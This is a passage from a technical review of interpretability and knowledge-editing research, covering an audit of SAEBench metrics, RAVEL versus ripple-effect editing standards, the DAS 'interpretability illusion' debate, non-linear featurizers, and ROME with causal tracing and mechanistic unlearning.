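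The test that trains a classifier on a few latents did better. With four latents, its scores had a correlation of +0.76 with true quality for single features the autoencoders had room for. The variant that uses 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable test in the audit overall. But neither version involves an edit, so they can't replace SCR, TPP or RAVEL for testing whether changing one attribute leaves the others unchanged.

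### What the audit leaves open about RAVEL

RAVEL needs a language model that can answer questions about Paris, so Chanin could not run it on artificial vectors. His results show that RAVEL's average score is repeatable, but not that it is valid, meaning that autoencoders closer to the model's own features score higher.

He tested whether ruining an autoencoder lowers its RAVEL score. He took a public autoencoder that scored 0.697 and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the vector. The score fell to 0.290, about the same as the 0.291 scored by an autoencoder with random weights and the same sparsity.

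RAVEL passes this check, but the check is easy. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, and both scores are far below that, so the model was also losing facts it should have kept. A shuffled decoder reconstructs almost nothing correctly, and SAEBench's RAVEL test does not restore what the reconstruction loses, so the fall to 0.29 may reflect bad reconstruction more than badly separated facts. The soft-frozen autoencoders were a harder check because they reconstruct fairly well, and RAVEL did not distinguish them from fully trained ones.

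### How far to trust the audit

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence is strongest for TPP's noise and for SCR with many deletions, and weaker elsewhere. All his training experiments use one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and he did not repeat the four long training runs with other seeds. He generated most of the artificial vectors with a single method, and real features may be related in other ways.

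Chanin tried three variations of the setup, such as making every feature half as common, and trained five autoencoders on each. With 10 deletions each time, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 across the variations. He takes this as further evidence against SCR, but much of the range could be noise, since each variation had only five autoencoders and one seed.

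TPP did better on the variations than on the original recipe, with correlations from +0.65 to +0.77. These figures include three deliberately damaged autoencoders and the perfect one, which makes a correct ranking easier. But on the original recipe, the correlation is only +0.18 even with the same kinds of extreme cases included. TPP's near-zero result on the original recipe may therefore depend on how that one set of vectors was made.

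The audit also affects SAEBench's comparison of autoencoder designs. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka and similar designs led by 30% to 40% on tests including SCR. They mostly used 20 deletions, where SCR still correlates positively with true quality in Chanin's experiments, so the lead may be real. But its size is doubtful because it depends on how long the autoencoders train. At 20 deletions, the SCR scores of both BatchTopK autoencoders fell by about 0.07 per billion training tokens, while the score of the sparser Matryoshka autoencoder rose slightly.

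Chanin's co-authors on SAEBench don't seem to have published a reply. SAEBench had already warned that some of its measures are noisy, and that the ranking of designs under SCR and TPP is stable from 5 to 50 deleted latents but not at 500, which is more than a person could reasonably inspect. Chanin's experiments also found problems at the settings SAEBench recommends.

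## Should changing one fact leave related facts alone?

If an edit changes a model's answer for Paris's country to Japan, it scores higher on the RAVEL benchmark when the model's answer for the continent stays Europe. A person who learned that Paris was in Japan would conclude that it was in Asia, and tests of knowledge editing check that the model's answer changes in the same way. Leaving the continent unchanged can therefore raise an edit's score on RAVEL and lower it on those tests.

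### Two standards for a good edit

Karvonen and colleagues illustrate RAVEL's standard with a model that places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) give almost the opposite example in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If Rome's country changes from Italy to France, they write, the language people speak in Rome and the country of the Colosseum change too. They call such consequences ripple effects and built the benchmark RippleEdits to check for them.

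RippleEdits takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database, and covers 54 relations, such as "mother" and "sibling". For each relation, Cohen and colleagues decided by hand which other relations depend on it. After an edit, tests of logical generalisation check that the dependent facts have changed, and tests of relation specificity check that other facts about the same subject have stayed the same. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should name Prince as that person's sibling, but it should not change its answer about Prince's mother. The topics covered by four more criteria include aliases and the siblings Prince already had.

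Even in this example, it is hard to decide which facts depend on which. One of the benchmark's own rules derives a person's mother from their sibling's mother, so adding a new sibling for Prince could also change who his mother is.

Cohen and colleagues score only edits that succeeded, and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. For each criterion, they compute accuracy for each edit and then average over edits. When they used the weight-editing method ROME on GPT-2, the model averaged 26.5% on logical generalisation and 37.6% on relation specificity. The edits often failed to change facts that should have changed, and also changed others that should have stayed the same.

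Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, test consequences with multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should give a new answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Each test has a chain of two to four facts, at least one of them edited, and three measures:

- the share of edited facts that the model recalls
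- the share of chains in which it recalls every fact when asked about each separately
- the share of chains for which it correctly answers at least one of three versions of the multi-hop question.

After ROME edits, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 88.3%, 84.6% and 7.4% on these measures. The last score is its accuracy on multi-hop questions, which was 40.5% before the edits. The edited model usually had every fact it needed but did not combine them. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its multi-hop accuracy to 19.9%.

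These standards serve different purposes. Someone who corrects an outdated fact wants the consequences to follow. Someone who studies how a model stores a city's country and continent needs to know whether one can change without the other, even if the result is impossible, such as a city in both Japan and Europe. Huang and colleagues draw the same distinction between RippleEdits and MQuAKE, which consider entailment, and RAVEL, which focuses on disentanglement.

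### Entailment, correlation and near independence

How far the two standards conflict depends on how the facts are related. A city's country determines its continent, except for a few countries, such as Russia, that lie on two. A city's country and language are only correlated. Geneva and Zurich are both in Switzerland, but most people speak French in Geneva and German in Zurich. A city's latitude and longitude are nearly independent.

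| Relation | Edit to Paris, with Tokyo as source | RAVEL's standard | Ripple-effect standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Country becomes Japan | Continent stays Europe | Continent becomes Asia |
| Entailment in reverse | Continent becomes Asia | Country stays France | Country must change, but nothing determines the new one |
| Correlation | Country becomes Japan | Language stays French | Japanese is likely but doesn't strictly follow |
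| Near independence | Latitude becomes 36° | Longitude stays 2° | Longitude stays 2° |

Whether one fact determines another can also depend on their values. Changing Paris's country to Japan determines its time zone, because Japan has only one, but changing it to the United States leaves several possibilities. Facts can also be nearly independent in pairs but not in larger groups. Latitude and longitude together determine a city's country, so giving Paris Tokyo's latitude while keeping its own longitude would put it in Algeria.

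An edit that moved Paris to Japan and changed all related facts to match would score badly on RAVEL. Japan is in Asia, and its time zone, latitude and longitude differ from those of Paris. Of the five attributes that RAVEL requires the edit to preserve, only the language could stay the same, so Isolation would be about 20, not far below the 30.1 of the DAS country feature in Llama2-7B. The MDAS feature is clearly better by RAVEL's standard, but the DAS edit might be better if related facts should change too.

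The Isolation score doesn't settle this question, because it counts "Asia" and "Africa" as equally wrong answers for Paris's continent after an edit moves the city to Japan. The type of error matters because edits can fail in different ways. Cohen and colleagues inspected 200 failures after ROME edits to GPT-2 and found that the model kept its old answer in 27% of cases, declined to answer in 31%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 42%.

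### Which attributes separate in Llama2-7B?

For cities, Huang and colleagues swap the feature for one attribute with a source city's, then measure how often the answers about each other attribute also take the source city's value (the Cause score). Country and language are hard to separate, as are latitude and longitude, but language and continent can be separated. The same pairs are hard to separate with all five supervised methods (RLAP, DBM, MDBM, DAS and MDAS).

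Entailment doesn't explain this pattern, since of the two pairs that stay entangled, one is correlated and the other is nearly independent. The result for latitude and longitude is more surprising, because under both standards changing one should not change the other. The model can't compute a city's longitude from its latitude, but it may represent the city's location as a whole, so that editing either coordinate copies part of the source city's location.

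*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that ripple effects come mainly from correlations in a model's internal space. That would fit the results for country and language, but the hypothesis concerns edits to weights, and Huang and colleagues did not test it.

With DAS, swapping the feature for any city attribute also tends to change the continent and the time zone. Swapping the continent feature changes the time zone in 62% of cases, which accounts for roughly 12 of the 33 points the feature loses on Isolation. This may be partly because most time zones in RAVEL begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so an edit that makes the model begin its answer with "Asia" also changes the start of the time zone. Some of RAVEL's prompts ask for an offset such as "UTC+5:30" instead, so scoring the two formats separately would show how much of the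 overlap comes from the wording.

MDAS reduces these side effects considerably, but Huang and colleagues conclude that it can't isolate the difficult pairs. The MDAS latitude feature has an Isolation score of 91.4, but it could still change the longitude in up to 43% of swaps if the other four attributes stayed intact.

Training for isolation can also produce a feature that barely captures the attribute it was trained to isolate. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained MDAS to isolate language in Llama-3.1-8B, and only 14.3% of swaps on held-out data gave the predicted answers. To find out where the feature worked, they linked two cities if swaps succeeded in both directions, then looked for groups in which at least 98% of pairs were linked. English-speaking cities formed one such group and Spanish-speaking cities another. The remaining cities had very low accuracy.

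Success within these groups is weak evidence that the feature encodes a city's language. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so an edit that did nothing would also succeed. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS can achieve isolation by "collapsing the target representation". Huang and colleagues' language feature for Llama2-7B worked better, with a Cause score of 51.7 on new cities, though the two studies used different models and scoring.

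### How separation changes across layers

Isolation for the MDAS country feature rises from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, which Huang and colleagues take to mean that Llama2-7B gradually disentangles the attributes.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports a similar peak for Llama-3.1 8B. The accuracy of a neuron mask for the country attribute rises from 52.6% at layer 8 to 60.4% at layer 15, then falls to about 50.5% by layer 24, roughly what an edit that changes nothing would score. But Muratore and Mathis report that their own method scores close to random directions at every layer on the city test.

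### Did the method fail, or does the model compute one fact from the other?

Suppose swapping a country feature at layer 8 makes the model place Paris in both Japan and Asia. The model may store the two facts separately, in which case the feature mixes them and the method has failed. Or the model may compute the continent from the country in later layers. Even a perfect country feature would then change the continent, and the low Isolation score would correctly describe the model.

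Isolation rises between layers 8 and 16, as we would expect if the model computes other attributes from the country. Swapping the country before that computation would also change everything that depends on it, while swapping it afterwards would change only the country. The rise could also occur if later tokens read the continent from the city's vector before layer 16 and the country only after it. A swap at layer 16 would then be too late to affect the continent, even if the vector still mixed the two facts. The published Isolation curve averages five attributes, so it doesn't show whether the continent follows this pattern.

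In GPT-2 small, however, DAS could change a city's country at layer 1 and nearly always preserve its continent. This edit would be impossible if the model could get the continent only by computing it from the country in later layers. Chaudhary and Geiger did not test new cities, but their result is still a reason to doubt that one fact must change with another inside a model just because it follows logically.

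Five methods find that country and language are entangled in Llama2-7B, and their agreement suggests that the entanglement is in the model rather than in the methods. However, all five swap neurons or linear directions at a single token and learn from the same cities, so they could share a weakness.

### Intervening before and after the second fact appears

A direct test would find a country feature at several layers and swap it before and after the layer where the continent is supposed to appear. If the model computes the continent from the country, the early swap should change both answers and the late swap should change only the country. A late swap of the continent feature should leave the country unchanged. The country feature would have to come from training that doesn't reward keeping the continent unchanged, because rewarding that selects against the effect being tested.

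Even then, an early swap from Tokyo would be ambiguous. The model would answer "Asia" whether it computed the continent from Japan or the feature had copied the continent along with the country. Using two cities in a country that spans two continents would avoid this ambiguity. Moscow and Vladivostok are both in Russia, but Moscow is in Europe and Vladivostok is in Asia. If we swap the country feature from each of them into Lima, a model that computes the continent from the country should give the same continent both times. If the feature also copies the source city's continent, the answers should differ. Few countries allow this comparison, so the test would be small.

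Researchers have tried parts of this approach on multi-hop questions, where the intermediate fact is easier to specify. *CaKE* (2025) replaces the representation of an intermediate entity in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then checks whether the final answer follows from the replacement. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) adds a useful control by using source prompts that differ from the base prompt in only one entity of the chain. A swap from Tokyo to Paris can't provide this control.

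Other work looks for the layer at which a model moves from one step to the next. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reads intermediate vectors as if they were the model's final output. By layer 5 the intermediate entity has a high probability, and after that layer the probability of the final answer rises. This would give a natural dividing point between the steps, but not every model need work in this order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that accounts based mainly on layer order do not easily explain why writing out intermediate steps helps, and proposes that models recall the entities in a chain with varying probability.

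*From Parameters to Answers* (2026) contains the experiment closest in subject, an intervention on a subspace for continent names. It uses 24 pairs of countries on different continents, with eight versions of the question for each pair, and compares the damage with that from random interventions. The researchers chose the earlier and later layers before running this expanded test, so they couldn't pick layers to fit its results. But the questions start from countries, so the experiment can't show whether a model uses a city's country to work out its continent.

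None of these experiments appears to test RAVEL's city attributes. Changing the scoring would be an easier first step. Mueller and colleagues score edits against a causal model in which country, continent and language are independent. Researchers could add an arrow from country to continent, train a separate feature for each version of the causal model so that neither has an advantage, and see which version better predicts the language model's answers after a swap.

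Li and colleagues show that failed swaps can also reveal a missing intermediate variable. They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a feature for the final answer that worked in about 78% of swaps. Swaps mostly succeeded when the two inputs had the same value for "A and B" and failed when they didn't. They therefore treated "A and B" as a separate variable and located it almost perfectly at another token. Analyzing failed country swaps the same way could show whether the continent answers follow the new country or are simply wrong.

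## Can a successful edit misrepresent how the model works?

A swap can succeed in making a model place Paris in Asia even if the model doesn't normally keep the continent in the part that was swapped. The swap may have opened a route to the answer that the model never uses by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can happen with directions found by DAS, which learns them by training on swaps.

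### A swap through an unused path

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden numbers. For an input $x$, the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the output always equals the input. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$. Changing $h_2$ would affect the output, but $h_2$ is always zero, so only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. A successful swap should make the network output 5.

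| Edit to the base state | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Swap along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the last row, the two original states differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the component of this difference along $(1, 1, 0)$ is $(2, 2, 0)$. Adding it to the base state gives $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The edit works because $h_1$ differs between the two inputs and $h_2$ can influence the output. Swapping either one alone doesn't change the output, but swapping along $(1, 1, 0)$ turns the difference in $h_1$ into a change in $h_2$. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ causally disconnected and $h_2$ dormant. Someone who looked only at the output would think that the network carries its input in $h_1$ and $h_2$.

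They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task with two names, where the model should give the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names into the residual stream, and heads in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them but contributes little to the task. It computes 3,072 numbers and reduces them to 768 before adding the result to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected from its output.

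The researchers trained DAS to find one direction for name order inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured the logarithm of the ratio of the correct name's probability to the wrong name's. The table shows how much each swap reduced this log ratio and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the model gave the wrong name a higher probability on average.

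| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole state | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, only the part that the later heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

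Swapping one direction in the MLP removes nearly half of the preference, but swapping everything in the MLP slightly strengthens it. Most of the effect also disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. The residual stream direction passes the equivalent test. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the later heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

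The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. The researchers also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The effect seems to depend on where the MLP is in the network, not on what it has learned.

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, as the RAVEL tests do. In the task with two names, the edit is at the last token, which also produces the answer, so any signal from earlier layers at that token must pass through the edited vector. In RAVEL, the edit is at the city's name, and information from that token may already have reached later tokens through lower layers, so using the residual stream is a weaker safeguard.

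### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, agree that such directions exist and are probably common, but they reject the word "illusion".

They object, among other things, that the MLP direction hardly works. When they repeated the experiment, they got the predicted answer in 4% of cases with the MLP and 70% with the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a swap can halve the measured preference without affecting behaviour, for instance by lowering the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%.

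That example is very different from this task, however. GPT-2 small typically gives the correct name about 33 times the probability of the incorrect one, and a 47% reduction on the logarithmic scale would lower this ratio to about 6. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial change from one component matters because several components often each carry part of a signal.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about a second experiment, which tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Training on a single pair can yield a direction that just produces that one answer and may not work for any other landmark.

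Their most technical objection is that the test for illusions would also reject $h_3$, which both sides accept as the right answer in the toy network. They split the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ into a part that can't affect the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a part that can, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping along the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so most of the effect seems to come from the disconnected part.

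This figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length of about 0.45. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which makes the edited state $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in their own example rescaling removes it. The objection still partly holds, because the disputed direction $(1, 1, 0)$ also passes the rescaled test. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, $(0, 2, 1)$, so every direction that has any effect has the same effective part. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output can depend on 768 directions, and the test gave different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

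The two sides really part over what counts as a model's own computation. In the toy network, we can replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with coordinates along $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$. The first contributes $x$ to the output and the second contributes $-x$, so the network computes

$$x - x + x.$$

Swapping along $(1, 1, 0)$ changes only the first term, giving $5 - 1 + 1 = 5$. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the network copies its input in more than one way and that DAS has found one of the copies. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible, and they show that after a rotation of the hidden state, the disputed direction plays the role that $h_3$ had before.

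They doubt that it describes GPT-2 correctly, because it would require strong signals that cancel almost exactly. They argue that such a direction should exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and that it seems unlikely that all these MLPs take part in the task. They also treat attention heads and MLPs as natural units, so they object to rotations that mix numbers from different components.

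The experiment with random weights favours Makelov and colleagues' view of how the unedited model gets its answer, because a direction that would exist whatever the MLP had learned is weak evidence of what it did learn. The dispute doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the output.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the vector, which limits how much it can add to what the model does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without that limit. They count an algorithm as a description of a network if swapping the algorithm's intermediate values always has the same effect as swapping the corresponding features. They then proved that if the featurizer can be any invertible function, every algorithm describes every network that meets these conditions:

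- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why this is possible. If every input has its own hidden state, a featurizer can in principle identify the input from that state. If some hidden state produces each output, the featurizer can map the result of a swap to a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The featurizer then works like a lookup table, so the match reflects the featurizer more than the network. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training on limited data would find such a featurizer.

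Their experiments show that training can find very flexible maps that do something similar. They returned to the original DAS study's small network, which compares two pairs of objects. With linear maps, accuracy for two candidate algorithms fell sharply at the third layer, which would suggest the relevant information becomes harder to reach there. With a 10-layer invertible network as the featurizer, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps still exceeded 80% accuracy.

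The maps could not match every algorithm, though. For an algorithm that simply stores the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers attribute this to a featurizer that was too small.

They also used the task with two names on Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps matched the proposed algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size and, less accurately, to the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. The researchers measured all these accuracies on examples kept out of training.

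The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an 8-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy later in training, and linear maps came close only on the fully trained model. The map complexity needed to reach a given accuracy is therefore informative about the model, even where the accuracy of the most flexible map is not.

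This makes gains from non-linear featurizers, like those that Arad and colleagues report from their competition, hard to interpret. A higher score could come from the featurizer isolating an attribute that no rotation can separate, or from the featurizer performing part of the computation itself. Allowing only linear maps avoids the second problem but could miss facts that the model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues compare this dilemma to the older debate about probes, in which researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

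The theorem does not apply directly to RAVEL, because the vector at "Paris" is the same whatever question follows, which violates the theorem's condition that different inputs produce different states. A single edited vector therefore has to give the right answers to both the continent question and the country question. This makes it harder for an edit to succeed while misrepresenting how the model works, but how much harder is an empirical question. Running the same featurizer on an untrained model, at several levels of complexity, would help answer it.

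### Which check meets which objection?

| Check | Objection it meets | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out entities and prompts | The method memorised its training examples | An unused path that works for all entities; some flexible maps on untrained models |
| A small linear subspace | The featurizer does the computation | An unused path along a single direction |
| Isolation score | The edit replaces the whole entity | An unused path that changes only one attribute |
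| Control on an untrained model | The method would succeed on any network | An unused path that appears only in trained models |
| Comparison with natural states | The edit puts the model into a state it never enters | An edit to something that merely accompanies the attribute |

Restricting an edit to a small subspace mainly guards against memorisation and overly flexible maps. It does little to stop the edit from working through paths the model doesn't normally use, because the disputed MLP direction has only one dimension. When Makelov and colleagues allowed DAS 100 dimensions, the reduction in preference rose only from 46.7% to 62%.

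The Isolation score is limited in a different way, because it measures which answers change and not how the edit changes them. The two-name experiment judged the swap on a single answer, whereas RAVEL also checks the answers about language, time zone and so on. An edit that worked through an unused path would lower the score if it disturbed those other answers, but the score would be perfect if only the continent changed.

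Controls with untrained models need some adjustment for RAVEL. A language model with random weights can't answer questions about Paris, so an edit has no correct answers to preserve. Researchers could instead train the featurizer to produce the answers of a hypothetical algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues did, or give random weights to only one part of a trained model, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP. Randomising a sparse autoencoder tests the effect of the autoencoder's training rather than the model's.

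The most direct check for a dormant path is to compare edited states with natural ones. Before the swap in GPT-2 small, the MLP's output depended only weakly on name order along the direction that affects the later heads. After the swap, this dependence was strong and reversed, which suggests that the edit made the MLP do something it doesn't normally do.

However, distance from natural states is a poor measure of this. The natural states of the toy network all lie on the line $(x, 0, x)$. The state from the disputed swap, $(3, 2, 1)$, is about 2.4 from this line, while the state from the accepted swap, $(1, 0, 5)$, is about 2.8 from it, so the disputed edit looks more natural by distance alone. The disputed edit reveals itself by setting $h_2$, which is otherwise always zero, to 2, but noticing this requires knowing which numbers the output depends on. In a language model, researchers would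 have to find out which later components read the edited direction, as Makelov and colleagues did for the direction in the residual stream.

RAVEL includes held-out data and an Isolation score, but no control on an untrained model or check on the edited states. A high score is therefore good evidence that an edit is selective and generalises, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses the feature in the same way.

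### Averages that hide where an explanation holds

An explanation can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others, which an average doesn't show. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues sort inputs by whether the explanation holds. They link two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then build groups of linked inputs, starting from the inputs with the most links. They also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

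The method works well on a task in which Gemma-2-2B-Instruct is given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and must identify who filled a particular container. The explanation being tested is that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs were linked, so the explanation looks poor.

The researchers sorted the inputs into those for which the explanation held and the rest. The first group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the rest mostly concerned statements four to nine. When the researchers selected new inputs by position alone, swaps within the selected group gave the predicted answer 90% of the time. Selecting them with a classifier that uses SAE latents raised this to 98%. These success rates are meaningful because most of the swaps should change the answer. If the four positions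 are equally common, only about a quarter of the swaps are between questions about the same position.

The same method is less conclusive for RAVEL's language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping the MDAS feature produced the predicted answer in only 14.3% of cases, but almost always did so within the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups. About 10% of all pairs were linked.

A made-up example shows how such an average can arise. Suppose that 30 out of 100 cities are English-speaking, 20 are Spanish-speaking, and the other 50 each have a language of their own. If swaps work only between cities with the same language, the number of successful swaps is

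$$30 \times 29 + 20 \times 19 = 1{,}250$$

out of $100 \times 99 = 9{,}900$, or 12.6%. From the average, one might think that the feature works about one time in eight for any city. In fact it always works within two groups and never works anywhere else.

But an edit that does nothing would produce the same pattern, so the groups alone don't show that the feature carries the language there. The classifier's 90% accuracy in assigning new cities to the right group doesn't show this either, because telling English-speaking, Spanish-speaking and other cities apart is close to predicting the language itself, which an ordinary probe could do.

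A better test for RAVEL would count only swaps between cities with different languages. If the feature encoded the language for only some cities, there would still be groups in which swaps work, whereas an edit that does nothing would produce no such groups.

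## Do these test results carry over to lasting edits and unlearning?

An interchange intervention lasts for a single run of the model. A developer who wants to correct a wrong fact or remove dangerous knowledge needs a lasting change. Whether it helps to find where the model stores that knowledge and make the change there depends on the method used to locate it.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They first located facts by causal tracing, which takes three runs. In the first, they gave the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal vectors. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one recorded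 vector, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs look up facts about the subject.

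The last step of an MLP multiplies a vector $k$, the key, by a weight matrix $W$ to produce an output, the value. ROME changes $W$ in one layer so that the key for the Space Needle produces a new value:

1. Compute the key $k_*$ by averaging the vector that reaches $W$ at the last token of the name, over a set of short random texts that end in the name.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
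3. Replace $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + (v_* - W k_*)\, \frac{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary over Wikipedia text.

With this formula we can work out what happens to every other subject. For a key $k$, the output changes by $v_* - Wk_*$ times the fraction

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle and should be close to 0 for everything else.

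Meng and colleagues judge an edit by three percentages. Efficacy is how often the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures specificity: the prompts concern similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as other landmarks in Seattle, and the old answer should stay ahead. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. These are the results for 7,500 false statements on GPT-2 XL:

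| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also gives the new answer for other subjects. Fine-tuning with a limit on the weight changes often fails on reworded prompts. ROME mostly avoids both problems.

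However, the neighbourhood score measures specificity by checking the same attribute of other entities, while RAVEL's Isolation score checks other attributes of the same entity. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, the model could still place every other Seattle landmark in Seattle but change its answer about who designed the Space Needle. ROME's only protection against this is the penalty in step 2, which seems weak, since ROME edits often changed unrelated facts about the same subject in Cohen and colleagues' tests of ripple effects.

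### Does causal tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and found that, on average, it worked best in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this match between tracing and editing holds for individual facts. If it does, a fact that tracing places in layer 17 should be easier to edit at layer 17 than a fact that tracing places elsewhere.

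The researchers traced 652 facts known to GPT-J through its MLP layers. Many appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. The researchers then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. They scored success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible.

At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

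These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and they varied the goal, for example by erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, a goal that closely copies the tracing experiment and has little practical use.

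Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. The residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs. Suppose layers 16 to 20 add 10 points for "Spain" when the model processes the name of a university in Madrid. An edit at layer 6 that adds 30 points for "Sweden" changes the answer even if the later layers still add 10 for "Spain".

The negative result concerns the choice of layer, but causal tracing did help with the choice of token. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

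### Editing the components that look a fact up

If an edit only overrides an old fact, the model may still give that fact when asked in a different way. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They distinguish components that look up a fact from those that later extract it and turn it into an answer. Because methods like causal tracing measure effects on the output, they expected these methods to be more likely to identify the extracting components.

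One of their datasets covers 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup components, the researchers trained probes at every layer to predict an athlete's sport, and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the components chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components, all the MLPs, or the whole model. All conditions except the last two trained the same number of weights.

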